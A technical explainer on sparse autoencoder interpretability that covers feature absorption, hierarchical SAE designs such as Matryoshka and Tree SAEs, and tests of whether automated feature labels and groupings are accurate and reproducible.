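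A wrong label at the bottom can misplace a feature at every level above. The HDBSCAN post lists the labels of 11 features that the algorithm had grouped by direction and whose top passages were mostly about cooking. Six labels mention food or baking, but the other five describe things like punctuation, "specific numerical values or data points" and spatial relationships. If a tree started from these labels, the numerical feature would probably join a group named "numbers and data", which might then go under "statistics" and finally "science and mathematics". The cooking branch would contain only six of the 11 features. Because each later step uses only names, nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

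A few wrong labels often do little harm to a group's name, because 27 correct labels outweigh three wrong ones. An error shared by many labels is worse, because it can create its own group. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's prompt to GPT-5 mini marked each token on which a feature fired with double angle brackets. Several of the labels mention these brackets, apparently because the model mistook them for part of the text, and the map includes a group for "placeholder markers" like these. Jakob Hansen describes a similar problem in GPT-2 Small, where a language model mislabelled most of a large group of features that respond to the previous token. Hansen noticed the group while building networks from the features' directions, but a tree based on labels could have put its features in different groups.

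A wrong group name misdescribes 30 features at the first level, 900 at the next, and 27,000 at the top. Even if each label and name is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a feature's label and the names of the three groups containing it are all right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

An accurate name can also hide an important feature. If 29 features in a group concern cooking and one concerns poisoning food, "cooking" is a reasonable name, but the feature a safety researcher most wants to find is no longer visible at any higher level. To limit both problems, the investigator can show the naming model some of the members' top passages at each level along with their labels, and ask it to list exceptions separately. The finished groups still need to be tested, as a later section explains.

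### Features that fit no group or several

The arithmetic above assumes that every feature belongs in exactly one group. If the investigator uses HDBSCAN and it leaves 90% of features ungrouped, the tree summarises only 100,000 of the million. Forcing the rest into the nearest group restores full coverage but makes the groups less coherent and their names less accurate. It is better to report the ungrouped share and keep those features searchable. Marcílio-Jr and Eler treat isolation as useful, because a point far from any dense group, or a landmark with few features around it, may represent a rare concept. This way, they found a feature for dashes and list markers inside a large punctuation cluster.

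Other features could plausibly belong to several groups. A feature for honey could go under food or under animals, next to bees, and most algorithms assign it to one without recording that the choice was close. Yan and colleagues use a method called ball mapper, which covers the features with overlapping balls of a fixed radius and links any two balls that share a feature. In their map, one ball contains sugar, honey and bee, and marks the border between food and animals. The radius affects the result as much as a threshold does in other methods. By default, they shrink it by 10% at a time until no ball holds more than five features, which gives fine detail but far too many groups for an overview.

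Overlap makes a tree longer, since a feature in three groups appears three times. An investigator can instead list each feature under one main group and add cross-references to the others. To check which groups depend on the settings, they can repeat the clustering with a different radius, threshold or number of groups and record how often each pair of features stays together. Pairs that separate after a small change are weak evidence for a group, even if the group's name sounds convincing.

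## Training dictionaries with built-in hierarchies

Grouping the features of a finished dictionary works best if the dictionary still contains general features to group the specific ones under. Larger ordinary SAEs tend to lose these general features. A small dictionary may have one feature for animals, while a larger one for the same model has separate features for elephants, dogs and horses, and an animal feature that no longer fires on any of the three. Researchers have therefore designed SAEs that keep both broad and narrow features. Some of these designs also record which narrow features belong under which broad one.

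### Why a bigger dictionary loses general concepts

Suppose a model represents any animal with a direction a, and adds a second direction e if the animal is an elephant. Both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles. The activation is then a + e for an elephant and, ignoring other details, a for any other animal. Two features can rebuild both activations perfectly in two different ways:

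| | "Animal" feature fires on | Direction of "elephant" feature | Features active for an elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | All animals | e | 2 |
| Absorption | All animals except elephants | a + e | 1 |

Training rewards sparsity, so it favours absorption, which gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature. The animal feature no longer fires on elephants, but someone who read its top passages would see horses, dogs and lions, label it "animals", and have no reason to suspect the exception.

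Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the problem its name and proved that the sparsity penalty encourages it. They describe the degree of absorption with a number δ between 0 and 1. In the elephant example, the elephant feature has the direction e + δa, and the animal feature fires on elephants with strength 1 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ:

(1 − δ)a + (e + δa) = a + e

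If elephants appear in a share p of the texts and other animals in a share q, the average total activation of the two features is

p(2 − δ) + q

This total keeps falling until δ reaches 1. If p is 1% and q is 9%, it falls from 0.11 to 0.10. The proof uses a penalty that does not depend on the lengths of the directions. Templeton and colleagues' penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, but it still falls from 2 to about 1.41 for an elephant text.

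In feature splitting, by contrast, narrower features replace a broad one entirely. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lower-case l. This need not be a problem, because the two features are easy to find and together cover the concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature is still there and seems to work.

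Absorption also undermines some ways of grouping features after training. The feature families in the previous section depend on how often a narrow feature fires together with a broad one. If the elephant feature has fully absorbed "animal", it never fires together with the animal feature, so the method would leave it out of the animal family. Comparing the two features' directions would still link them, since a and a + e have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

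### Measuring absorption

Measuring absorption requires knowing where a feature should fire. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that appeared to detect words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature for "short" fired instead. The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

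Their measure of absorption has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary probe on the raw activations to detect each first letter.
2. Find the features that detect the letter. Begin with the best one, and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the right tokens and rarely fires on wrong ones. Needing more than one feature is a sign of splitting.
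3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
4. Estimate the effect of ablating each active feature on those tokens. Absorption has occurred if one feature has a much larger effect than any other and its direction partly matches the probe's.

The absorption rate is then

(tokens with absorption) / (tokens with that letter that the probe identifies correctly)

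Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates.

These rates are probably too low, because the measure misses cases where several features share the absorbed concept or the broad feature still fires weakly. In an experiment with artificial data where the strength of the broad concept varied slightly, its feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the narrow concept was also present. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the information about the first letter to another token. The larger limitation is that most concepts are harder to check than spelling. Nobody has a complete list of the texts on which a deception feature should fire, so its absorption rate is much harder to estimate.

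### Nested dictionaries

The most established remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary whose first features also form a smaller dictionary, which contains a smaller one still. Each has to rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it. The loss is

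L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − b − Σᵢ≤ₘ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖² + α L_aux

where m runs over the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and L_aux is a standard extra term that discourages features from going permanently silent. The main experiment used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

This penalises absorption in the elephant example. Suppose "animal" is feature 100 and "elephant" is feature 20,000, so the three smallest dictionaries contain "animal" but not "elephant". When the animal feature fires on an elephant text, each of these dictionaries leaves out only e, for a squared error of 1. If the feature doesn't fire, each leaves out both a and e, and the squared error rises to 2. Absorption therefore adds 3 to the loss on every elephant text. It still frees a place for another active feature, but that feature would have to reduce the error by more than 3 for absorption to lower the loss.

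Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary of the same size, using the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 40 active features per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer to train. They explained two percentage points less of the variance, a small loss compared with the fall in absorption. With more active features, their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK's did. They were also better for removing an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka's scores mostly held steady or improved, while those of other designs often fell.

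The balance between learning general concepts and reconstructing activations depends on the loss. When Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the full dictionary, the model's predictions improved but absorption got worse. Using ten nested dictionaries instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions worse and the features harder to interpret.

Matryoshka SAEs showed no benefit in models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers can list features of the board in advance. They did about as well as other designs when few features were active and somewhat worse when more than about 150 were. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 is a large share of the chess model's 512 dimensions, so the result may not apply to larger models. But few other tests use known features unrelated to spelling, so the evidence for the design is narrower than it looks from the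 absorption rates.

A Matryoshka dictionary arranges features roughly from general to specific, but it doesn't record which specific features belong to which general one. An investigator who wants a tree still has to work out the links afterwards.

### Giving each broad feature its own small dictionary

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the links into the dictionary by attaching a small SAE to every feature of a larger one. They rely on earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a refinement. "Corgi", for example, is "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The reconstruction is

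x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼ dⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼ x))

where j runs over the active broad features, or parents, and zⱼ and dⱼ are a parent's activation and direction. Vⱼ compresses the model's activation to four or eight numbers, SAEⱼ selects one of the parent's 16 or 64 narrow features, or children, and Uⱼ expands the result to full size.

This is a mixture-of-experts design: each small SAE runs only when its parent is active, so the dictionary gains many features for little extra computation. With 16,384 parents and 16 children each, it gains 262,144 narrow features. If 32 parents are active and each compresses the activation to four numbers, compressing and expanding take about as much computation as encoding 256 more top-level features.

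Muchane and colleagues trained the design on activations from Gemma 2 2B as it read Wikipedia in many languages. One parent feature fired on text about marriage, and its children fired on engagement, divorce and marriage itself. The design had lower absorption than standard SAEs and reconstructed activations more accurately. Some of the better reconstruction is expected, because each of the 32 active parents can add a child, which allows up to 64 active features per token instead of 32.

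The broad features also depended less on the language of the text. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 features appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for a standard SAE. This count can range from 0 for identical lists to 16 for lists with no features in common, so just over half of the features still differed.

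The hierarchy has only two levels, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. This works well for alternatives such as dog breeds, but less well for text that combines several aspects of one subject. Muchane and colleagues report that some features remain hard to interpret and that reconstruction is still far from perfect.

### A forest of features

*From Atoms to Trees* trains four SAEs together, one for each level of a hierarchy, and links features between levels during training. The SAEs have 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, and each rebuilds the activation on its own with about 50 active features. Every 5,000 training steps, each feature outside the smallest dictionary is matched to the feature in the next smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder weights, which becomes its parent. The 20% with the weakest matches get no parent, so that unusual features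 aren't forced into unsuitable groups.

To make a parent match its children, the design adds a penalty on the difference between the parent's contribution and their combined contribution:

‖fₚ(x) dₚ − Σ_c f_c(x) d_c‖²

where p is the parent and c runs over its children. Training also occasionally replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's, at a rate of 5%, and the SAE has to rebuild the activation with this substitute.

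In the forest, the children together stand in for their parent and represent the same thing in more detail, whereas in Muchane and colleagues' design each child adds detail to its parent. The forest thus makes use of feature splitting. A broad feature can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, while the smaller dictionary keeps the original.

In Gemma 2 2B, one tree began with a feature for science, technology and research. One of its children covered scientific disciplines, and that feature's children included one for the word "science" and one for the names of disciplines such as biology. The researchers compared the forest with four separately trained SAEs whose features they linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. Parents and children fired together more often in the forest, and a language model judged more of its links to be genuine. Removing the penalty raised a measure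 of mismatch between the parents' firing and their children's from 21.3 to 29.7, while removing the random replacements raised it only to 22.2.

The largest dictionary in the forest scored 0.922 on an absorption benchmark where higher is better, compared with 0.844 for a separate SAE of the same size. It explained almost the same share of variance (71.0% compared with 71.2%). At the smallest dictionary size, the separate SAE scored slightly higher (0.988 compared with 0.983). The number of levels is fixed in advance, though some subjects may need more than others. A child feature can also be active when its parent is not, so an inactive parent doesn't prove that the general concept is absent.

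### Why firing together does not prove kinship

Most methods for finding parent and child features in a trained dictionary check whether the parent fires whenever the child does. *Tree SAE* calls this test activation coverage and argues, with two kinds of counterexample, that it is necessary but not sufficient.

One parent feature fires on about 20% of all tokens and has no recognisable meaning. It happened to be active whenever many narrower features were, so the test made it the parent of unrelated concepts. The other parent is a time feature, which fires on words such as "today" and "morning". The test gave it two sensible children, for more specific uses of time words, and a third that fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature fired only weakly on the political words, but the test counts any activation above zero, so it treated weak activations the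 same as strong ones.

The researchers therefore add a second requirement, that the parent must help to rebuild the child's concept. They train a probe to detect when the child fires and use the probe's direction, d*, to represent that concept. The score for a pair is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

The minimum is high only if both features point partly in the concept's direction. In the elephant example, suppose the probe's direction is an equal mix of a and e. With separate animal and elephant features, that direction has a dot product of 0.71 with each, so the pair scores 0.71. The time feature contributes little to the direction for political words, so that pair scores low despite its perfect coverage.

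A Tree SAE builds in both requirements. It sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active, which guarantees coverage. It also uses a nested loss like Matryoshka's, which trains the first level to rebuild the model's activation alone, then the first two levels together, and so on down the tree. This encourages parents to represent the general part of a concept and children to add the rest. A fixed tree could leave many children under parents that rarely fire, so training periodically moves inactive children to parents that are active often or rebuild activations poorly.

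On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 features, Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better. Features with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they generally covered different cases. Another test measured how often a parent and its child were both among the five features closest to the probe's direction. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in other designs, but the test closely resembles the requirement that guided the Tree SAE design, so it is weaker evidence than the independent comparison in the next section.

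Tree SAEs have many more silent features than other designs, because a child feature can't fire unless its parent does. Some parent-child pairs also fail the reconstruction requirement, because the loss encourages but doesn't enforce it. An investigator should therefore check the links even in a dictionary with a built-in tree. Coverage can't be used for this check, because the design guarantees it.

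### Whether larger dictionaries recover the lost concepts

All these designs assume that an ordinary dictionary will keep losing general concepts as it grows. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, challenge that assumption. They start from the hypothesis that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, only a few of which are active on any input. From this they prove that, if a dictionary allows the right number of active features, increasing its size should recover more and more of the basic features, starting with the most common. In their result, a dictionary of size m is sure to recover feature i if

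pᵢ ≥ C × (sum of pⱼ over all features beyond the m most common)

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active and C is a constant. As m grows, the sum shrinks and more features meet the condition. A version for families of related features predicts that a large enough dictionary will recover parents and children together.

The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained dictionaries on 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the size from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger one. They also looked for features corresponding to known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. For every level of these hierarchies, dictionaries with 65,536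 or 131,072 features had the best average recovery.

Some general concepts disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and then returned. The table shows how often the best feature for texts beginning with "a" fired on four kinds of beginning:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

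At 2,048 features, the dictionary had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each contained part of the general "a" direction. Chanin and colleagues call this pattern absorption. At 131,072 features, the narrow features no longer contained the general direction, and the "a" feature fired on all four groups again.

Peng and colleagues explain this with three related concepts: pet, dog and cat. If a dictionary has room for only one feature, the best choice is roughly "pet". With room for two, the best choices are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can represent each concept separately.

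Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because the elephant example has enough features for both concepts and sparsity still favours absorption. The number of active features also matters. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the "a" feature no longer disappeared at medium sizes. Absorption helps a TopK dictionary only if another feature can use the freed place. If there are already enough places, the "animal" and "elephant" features can both be active without displacing another feature. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features.

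This seriously challenges the view that bigger dictionaries inevitably lose general concepts, but it doesn't yet settle the question for language models' internal activations. Peng and colleagues did not test the residual stream, where Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues' residual-stream dictionaries had at most about 65,000 features, so they might fall in the range where general concepts are temporarily missing. Their finding that sparser dictionaries absorb more also fits the new explanation. However, dictionaries with many active features had a different fault, in which the first-letter features fired on too many wrong tokens.

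The proof for parents and children also assumes that a child can fire more strongly than its parent. Full absorption works in the elephant example because both concepts have a strength of 1, so the animal feature can switch off. If "elephant" had a strength of 1.5 and "animal" 1, the absorbed version would supply 1.5a, and the animal feature would have to contribute −0.5a to correct it. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so the reconstruction would be imperfect. It isn't clear how often real concepts behave this way.

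If the theory holds for language models, grouping a finished dictionary's features by direction could become less effective as dictionaries improve. Peng and colleagues suggest that the features near Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature point in similar directions because each contains part of a shared San Francisco concept. In their own dictionaries, the median cosine similarity among features for different beginnings with "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072.

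They instead looked for parent and child features by correlating their activity, and found 114,762 pairs in the largest Gemini dictionary, some of which form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The objection in *Tree SAE* also applies to these pairs, since correlated activity alone doesn't show that two concepts are related.

For now, Matryoshka SAEs have more direct evidence from language models. An ordinary dictionary with more active features is also worth training, because it may keep the general concepts without a special loss function.

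### Averaging over a conversation turn

A different way to get more general features is to change the amount of text that each one describes. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn in a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn with T tokens, the input is

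x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

The rest of the training is the same as for an ordinary SAE. Details that change from token to token, such as the current word or part of speech, largely average out, while the topic, tone and purpose of the message remain. The method also leaves much less to read. With 128 active features per input, a turn-averaged SAE produces 128 feature activations for a 300-token answer, compared with 38,400 for an ordinary SAE.

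Der and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concern digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE has a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. They chose their examples by hand to illustrate this contrast, so these don't show how often it occurs.

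Anthropic's summary of the work reports two broader tests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time when asked which list described a turn more completely. Given a list of features and ten turns, it picked the matching turn 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often name particular words. Turn-averaged features are therefore better for identifying what kind of message the model wrote, and ordinary ones for identifying exactly what it contained.

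Averaging can also hide a concept that appears only briefly. If a concept has a strength of 6 on one token of a 300-token answer and is absent from the rest, its average strength is 0.02. A short sign of deception in a long answer could be missed this way, so an investigator looking for such signs still needs features for individual tokens.

Der and colleagues also trained a nested version that provides both. Half of its features have to rebuild the average, and the full set has to rebuild each token. The table gives the squared error as a share of the original squared size, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting zero:

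| Dictionary | Error on the turn average | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested version performs nearly as well as the specialised dictionary on each task, but in the examples it missed some of the general properties that the turn-averaged SAE found, such as the automotive subject of a blog outline.

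Turn-averaged features describe longer stretches of text, but they don't form a hierarchy of concepts. The training still rewards sparsity, so a feature for messages about animals could likewise fail to activate on messages about elephants because a narrower elephant feature has absorbed that case.

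## Judging whether a summary is accurate and useful

A language model can reduce a dictionary of a million features to a page of group names, and the page may look convincing even if it is inaccurate. There is no correct summary to check it against, because the model being studied learned its representations in training and nobody has a list of what they stand for. Several different summaries could also be right, since many features could belong to more than one group.

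A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200.

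In a more realistic test, some features were much rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Real features probably aren't independent random directions like these, so the percentages may not apply to language models. The test still shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that don't match the true features.

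### Five questions to ask

Without an answer key, the evidence has to come from several tests, each of which answers a different question:

| Question | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label fit the members? | Predict from the label where each member fires | Whether the members matter to the model |
| Are the groups coherent? | Pick out a group's members from similar outsiders | Whether another grouping would be as good |
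| Does the hierarchy hold? | Check that broad features are more general and fire when narrow ones do | Whether the model uses the hierarchy |
| Does the summary predict interventions? | State the expected effect of changing a group, then change it | Whether the summary covers other behaviours |
| Does it help someone find something out? | Compare investigators who have the summary with others who don't | Whether it would help with a different problem |

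Good results on one question are weak evidence of good results on the others. In Patel and colleagues' groups for addition prompts, for example, the labels fitted the group members well, but almost none described a step of the arithmetic.

### How a poor label can score well

Most published scores answer the question about labels. Besides detection tests, the pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* offers fuzzing, in which a model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. With equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, a detection score is

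½ × (share of firing passages that match the label + share of non-firing passages that don't)

A vague label does well on the first half of this formula because it matches every passage where the feature fires. The second half should penalise vagueness, but it does so only if the non-firing passages are close enough to the subject. Suppose a feature fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge, and 4% of random passages mention some landmark:

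| Label | Score against random passages | Score against passages about other landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| "The Golden Gate Bridge" | 100% | 100% |
| "Famous landmarks" | 98% | 50% |

Against random passages, the vague label looks almost perfect. Against passages about other landmarks, it does no better than guessing.

The vague label's 4% error rate is also a serious problem when someone uses the label to search. If the feature fires in one passage in 10,000, a million passages contain 100 where it fires and about 40,000 that match "famous landmarks". The searcher would have to read about 400 passages for each one that activates the feature.

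Scores can also be too high because the judge makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the labels. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong, and the judge approves all 80 correct ones. It would approve 84 labels in total if it caught 16 of the errors, but 96 if it caught only four because it makes the same mistakes as the labelling model.

This problem is greatest when the judge only rates how well a label suits some passages. For example, Marcílio-Jr and Eler's labelling model treated the brackets around marked tokens as part of the text, and a judge given the same brackets could easily rate the resulting label highly. Comparing predictions with recorded activations is safer, because those activations don't depend on a language model's judgement. It also helps to use a judge from another developer and to have people grade a random sample.

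### A label that fits 18 features out of 20

Even an honest average can hide the members that matter most. Suppose an investigator groups 20 features behind flattery and labels the group "words of praise". The label fits 18 of them. Of the other two, one makes the model agree with the user's opinions and the other suppresses criticism. The investigator ablates different parts of the group and measures the log-probability difference between flattering and candid answers, with these invented results:

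| Features ablated | Behaviour metric | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| The 18 that fit the label | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| The two that don't | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| All 20 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The label describes 90% of the group's members but only 8% of its effect (0.2 out of 2.6). Someone who relied on the label would conclude that the model's flattery comes from a tendency to use words of praise. They might then try to fix this by suppressing those words, which would leave most of the flattery in place.

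Spot checks could easily miss the error. If a reviewer reads five of the 20 features at random, the chance of missing both exceptions is (15 × 14) / (20 × 19), or 55%. A safer approach is to start with the members that have the largest effects and publish a list of those that don't fit. The drops in this example add up, but interactions between features often prevent this, so the investigator should ablate the fitting members as one group and the exceptions as another. For a map of a whole dictionary, which isn't tied to a single behaviour, the investigator can choose several behaviours in advance and report how much of each effect the labels cover.

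### Testing whether a hierarchy holds

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a hierarchy of features. They worked with images, and in one example, "tennis" is the parent and "tennis racket" is a child.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a coherent meaning | Similarity of the images on which it fires |
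| The parent is more general than the child | Share of pairs in which the parent's images are less alike than the child's |
| Children of one parent are related | Similarity between the average images of the children |
| The parent is active whenever a child is | P(parent active, given that the child is active) |
| The parent fires at least as strongly as the child | Share of images where this is true, when both are active |
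| An active parent usually has an active child | P(at least one child active, given that the parent is active) |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

The last measure can detect a form of absorption that the fourth would not. Suppose a child fires on three images with strengths of 1, 2 and 3, while its parent fires with strengths of 3, 2 and 1. The parent is always active when the child is, so the fourth measure is 100%. But the rank correlation is −1, because the parent weakens as the child gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, in contrast to the hard form, in which the parent stops firing.

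They trained six kinds of SAE on the outputs of three image encoders, including CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. Most of these SAEs don't record which features are parents and which are children. The researchers therefore used 500,000 images to build hierarchies from how often features fired together, and another 500,000 to evaluate them. These are the average results for CLIP over repeated training runs:

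| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Muchane and colleagues' design | 6,137 | 0 |

The sixth design, which uses matching pursuit, produced no hierarchy on CLIP because its training discourages similar features from firing together. Only the Matryoshka version with nested sparsity levels, which has to rebuild each input with several different numbers of active features, produced many features beyond the second level.

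Ordinary TopK did well on the requirements about meaning, with more general parents and closely related children, but poorly on those about activation strength. The Matryoshka version with nested dictionaries improved the activation patterns, but its parents were more general than their children only about as often as expected by chance. Muchane and colleagues' design guarantees that parents and children fire together, but its children were usually more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. Soft absorption persisted in both Matryoshka versions and in Muchane and colleagues' design.

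Some groups made sense only when considering how CLIP was trained. One parent feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, apparently because all three appear with the word "pool". Another hierarchy put angels with birds, probably because of their wings. A person would notice these oddities at once, but the seven measures don't fully capture them.

A meaningless feature fires on unrelated images, so it can look like a very general parent. Grandien and colleagues therefore advise checking that features are coherent before trusting the measures of structure. They checked these measures against ImageNet, an image collection with a known hierarchy. The researchers used the same kind of co-firing to construct most of the hierarchies, so the requirement that parents fire with their children is partly built into the results.

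The study is the most systematic test of feature hierarchies so far, but its results are for images. Muchane and colleagues developed their design for language, where it may do better. The requirements apply to language models with little change, as long as researchers replace the image similarities with a suitable measure for text.

### Whether another training run finds the same features

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary were a complete list of a model's features, changing the seed should make little difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

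Features come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to match those in one dictionary with those in another. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs matched it to the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

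By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, though longer training increased it. Overlap was also higher for ReLU dictionaries than for TopK ones, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap between smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2.

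Features without a counterpart in another dictionary can still be easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865, above the average of 0.72. Its nearest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A high label score therefore doesn't mean that a second dictionary would contain the feature. An investigator who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary also can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

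The number of active features, k, also affects agreement. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds with k = 64, 56% with k = 128, and almost none with k = 256, even after training on a billion tokens. Allowing more active features, which Peng and colleagues suggest could preserve general concepts, might therefore make the dictionary harder to reproduce.

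The same study found that six statistics from a single run predicted, with an AUC of 0.869, which features were stable. Someone with only one dictionary could use such a prediction to mark the features least likely to reappear.

Unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had weak effects individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. As a set, however, they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run. Two dictionaries can divide the same region into different features.

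A group of features may be more reproducible than its members. To test this, an investigator can group the features of a second dictionary in the same way and check whether the main groups reappear. Rerunning the clustering on the same dictionary is a weaker test because it can only show that the clustering is stable.

### Random models and random directions

Another control is to apply the whole procedure to an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the features. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

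In many cases, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap narrowed in larger models. When the researchers instead gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

One likely explanation is that a random network still responds consistently to each token. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the word "lion", and the label "the word lion" will predict very well when it fires. The label is accurate, but it describes a pattern in the text that even an untrained network preserves.

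To distinguish such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, since a feature that fires on unrelated tokens also has high entropy.

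Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. Some of the salmon's brain regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analyses tested many regions without correcting for chance findings. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should test each explanation against specific alternatives, such as a random network.

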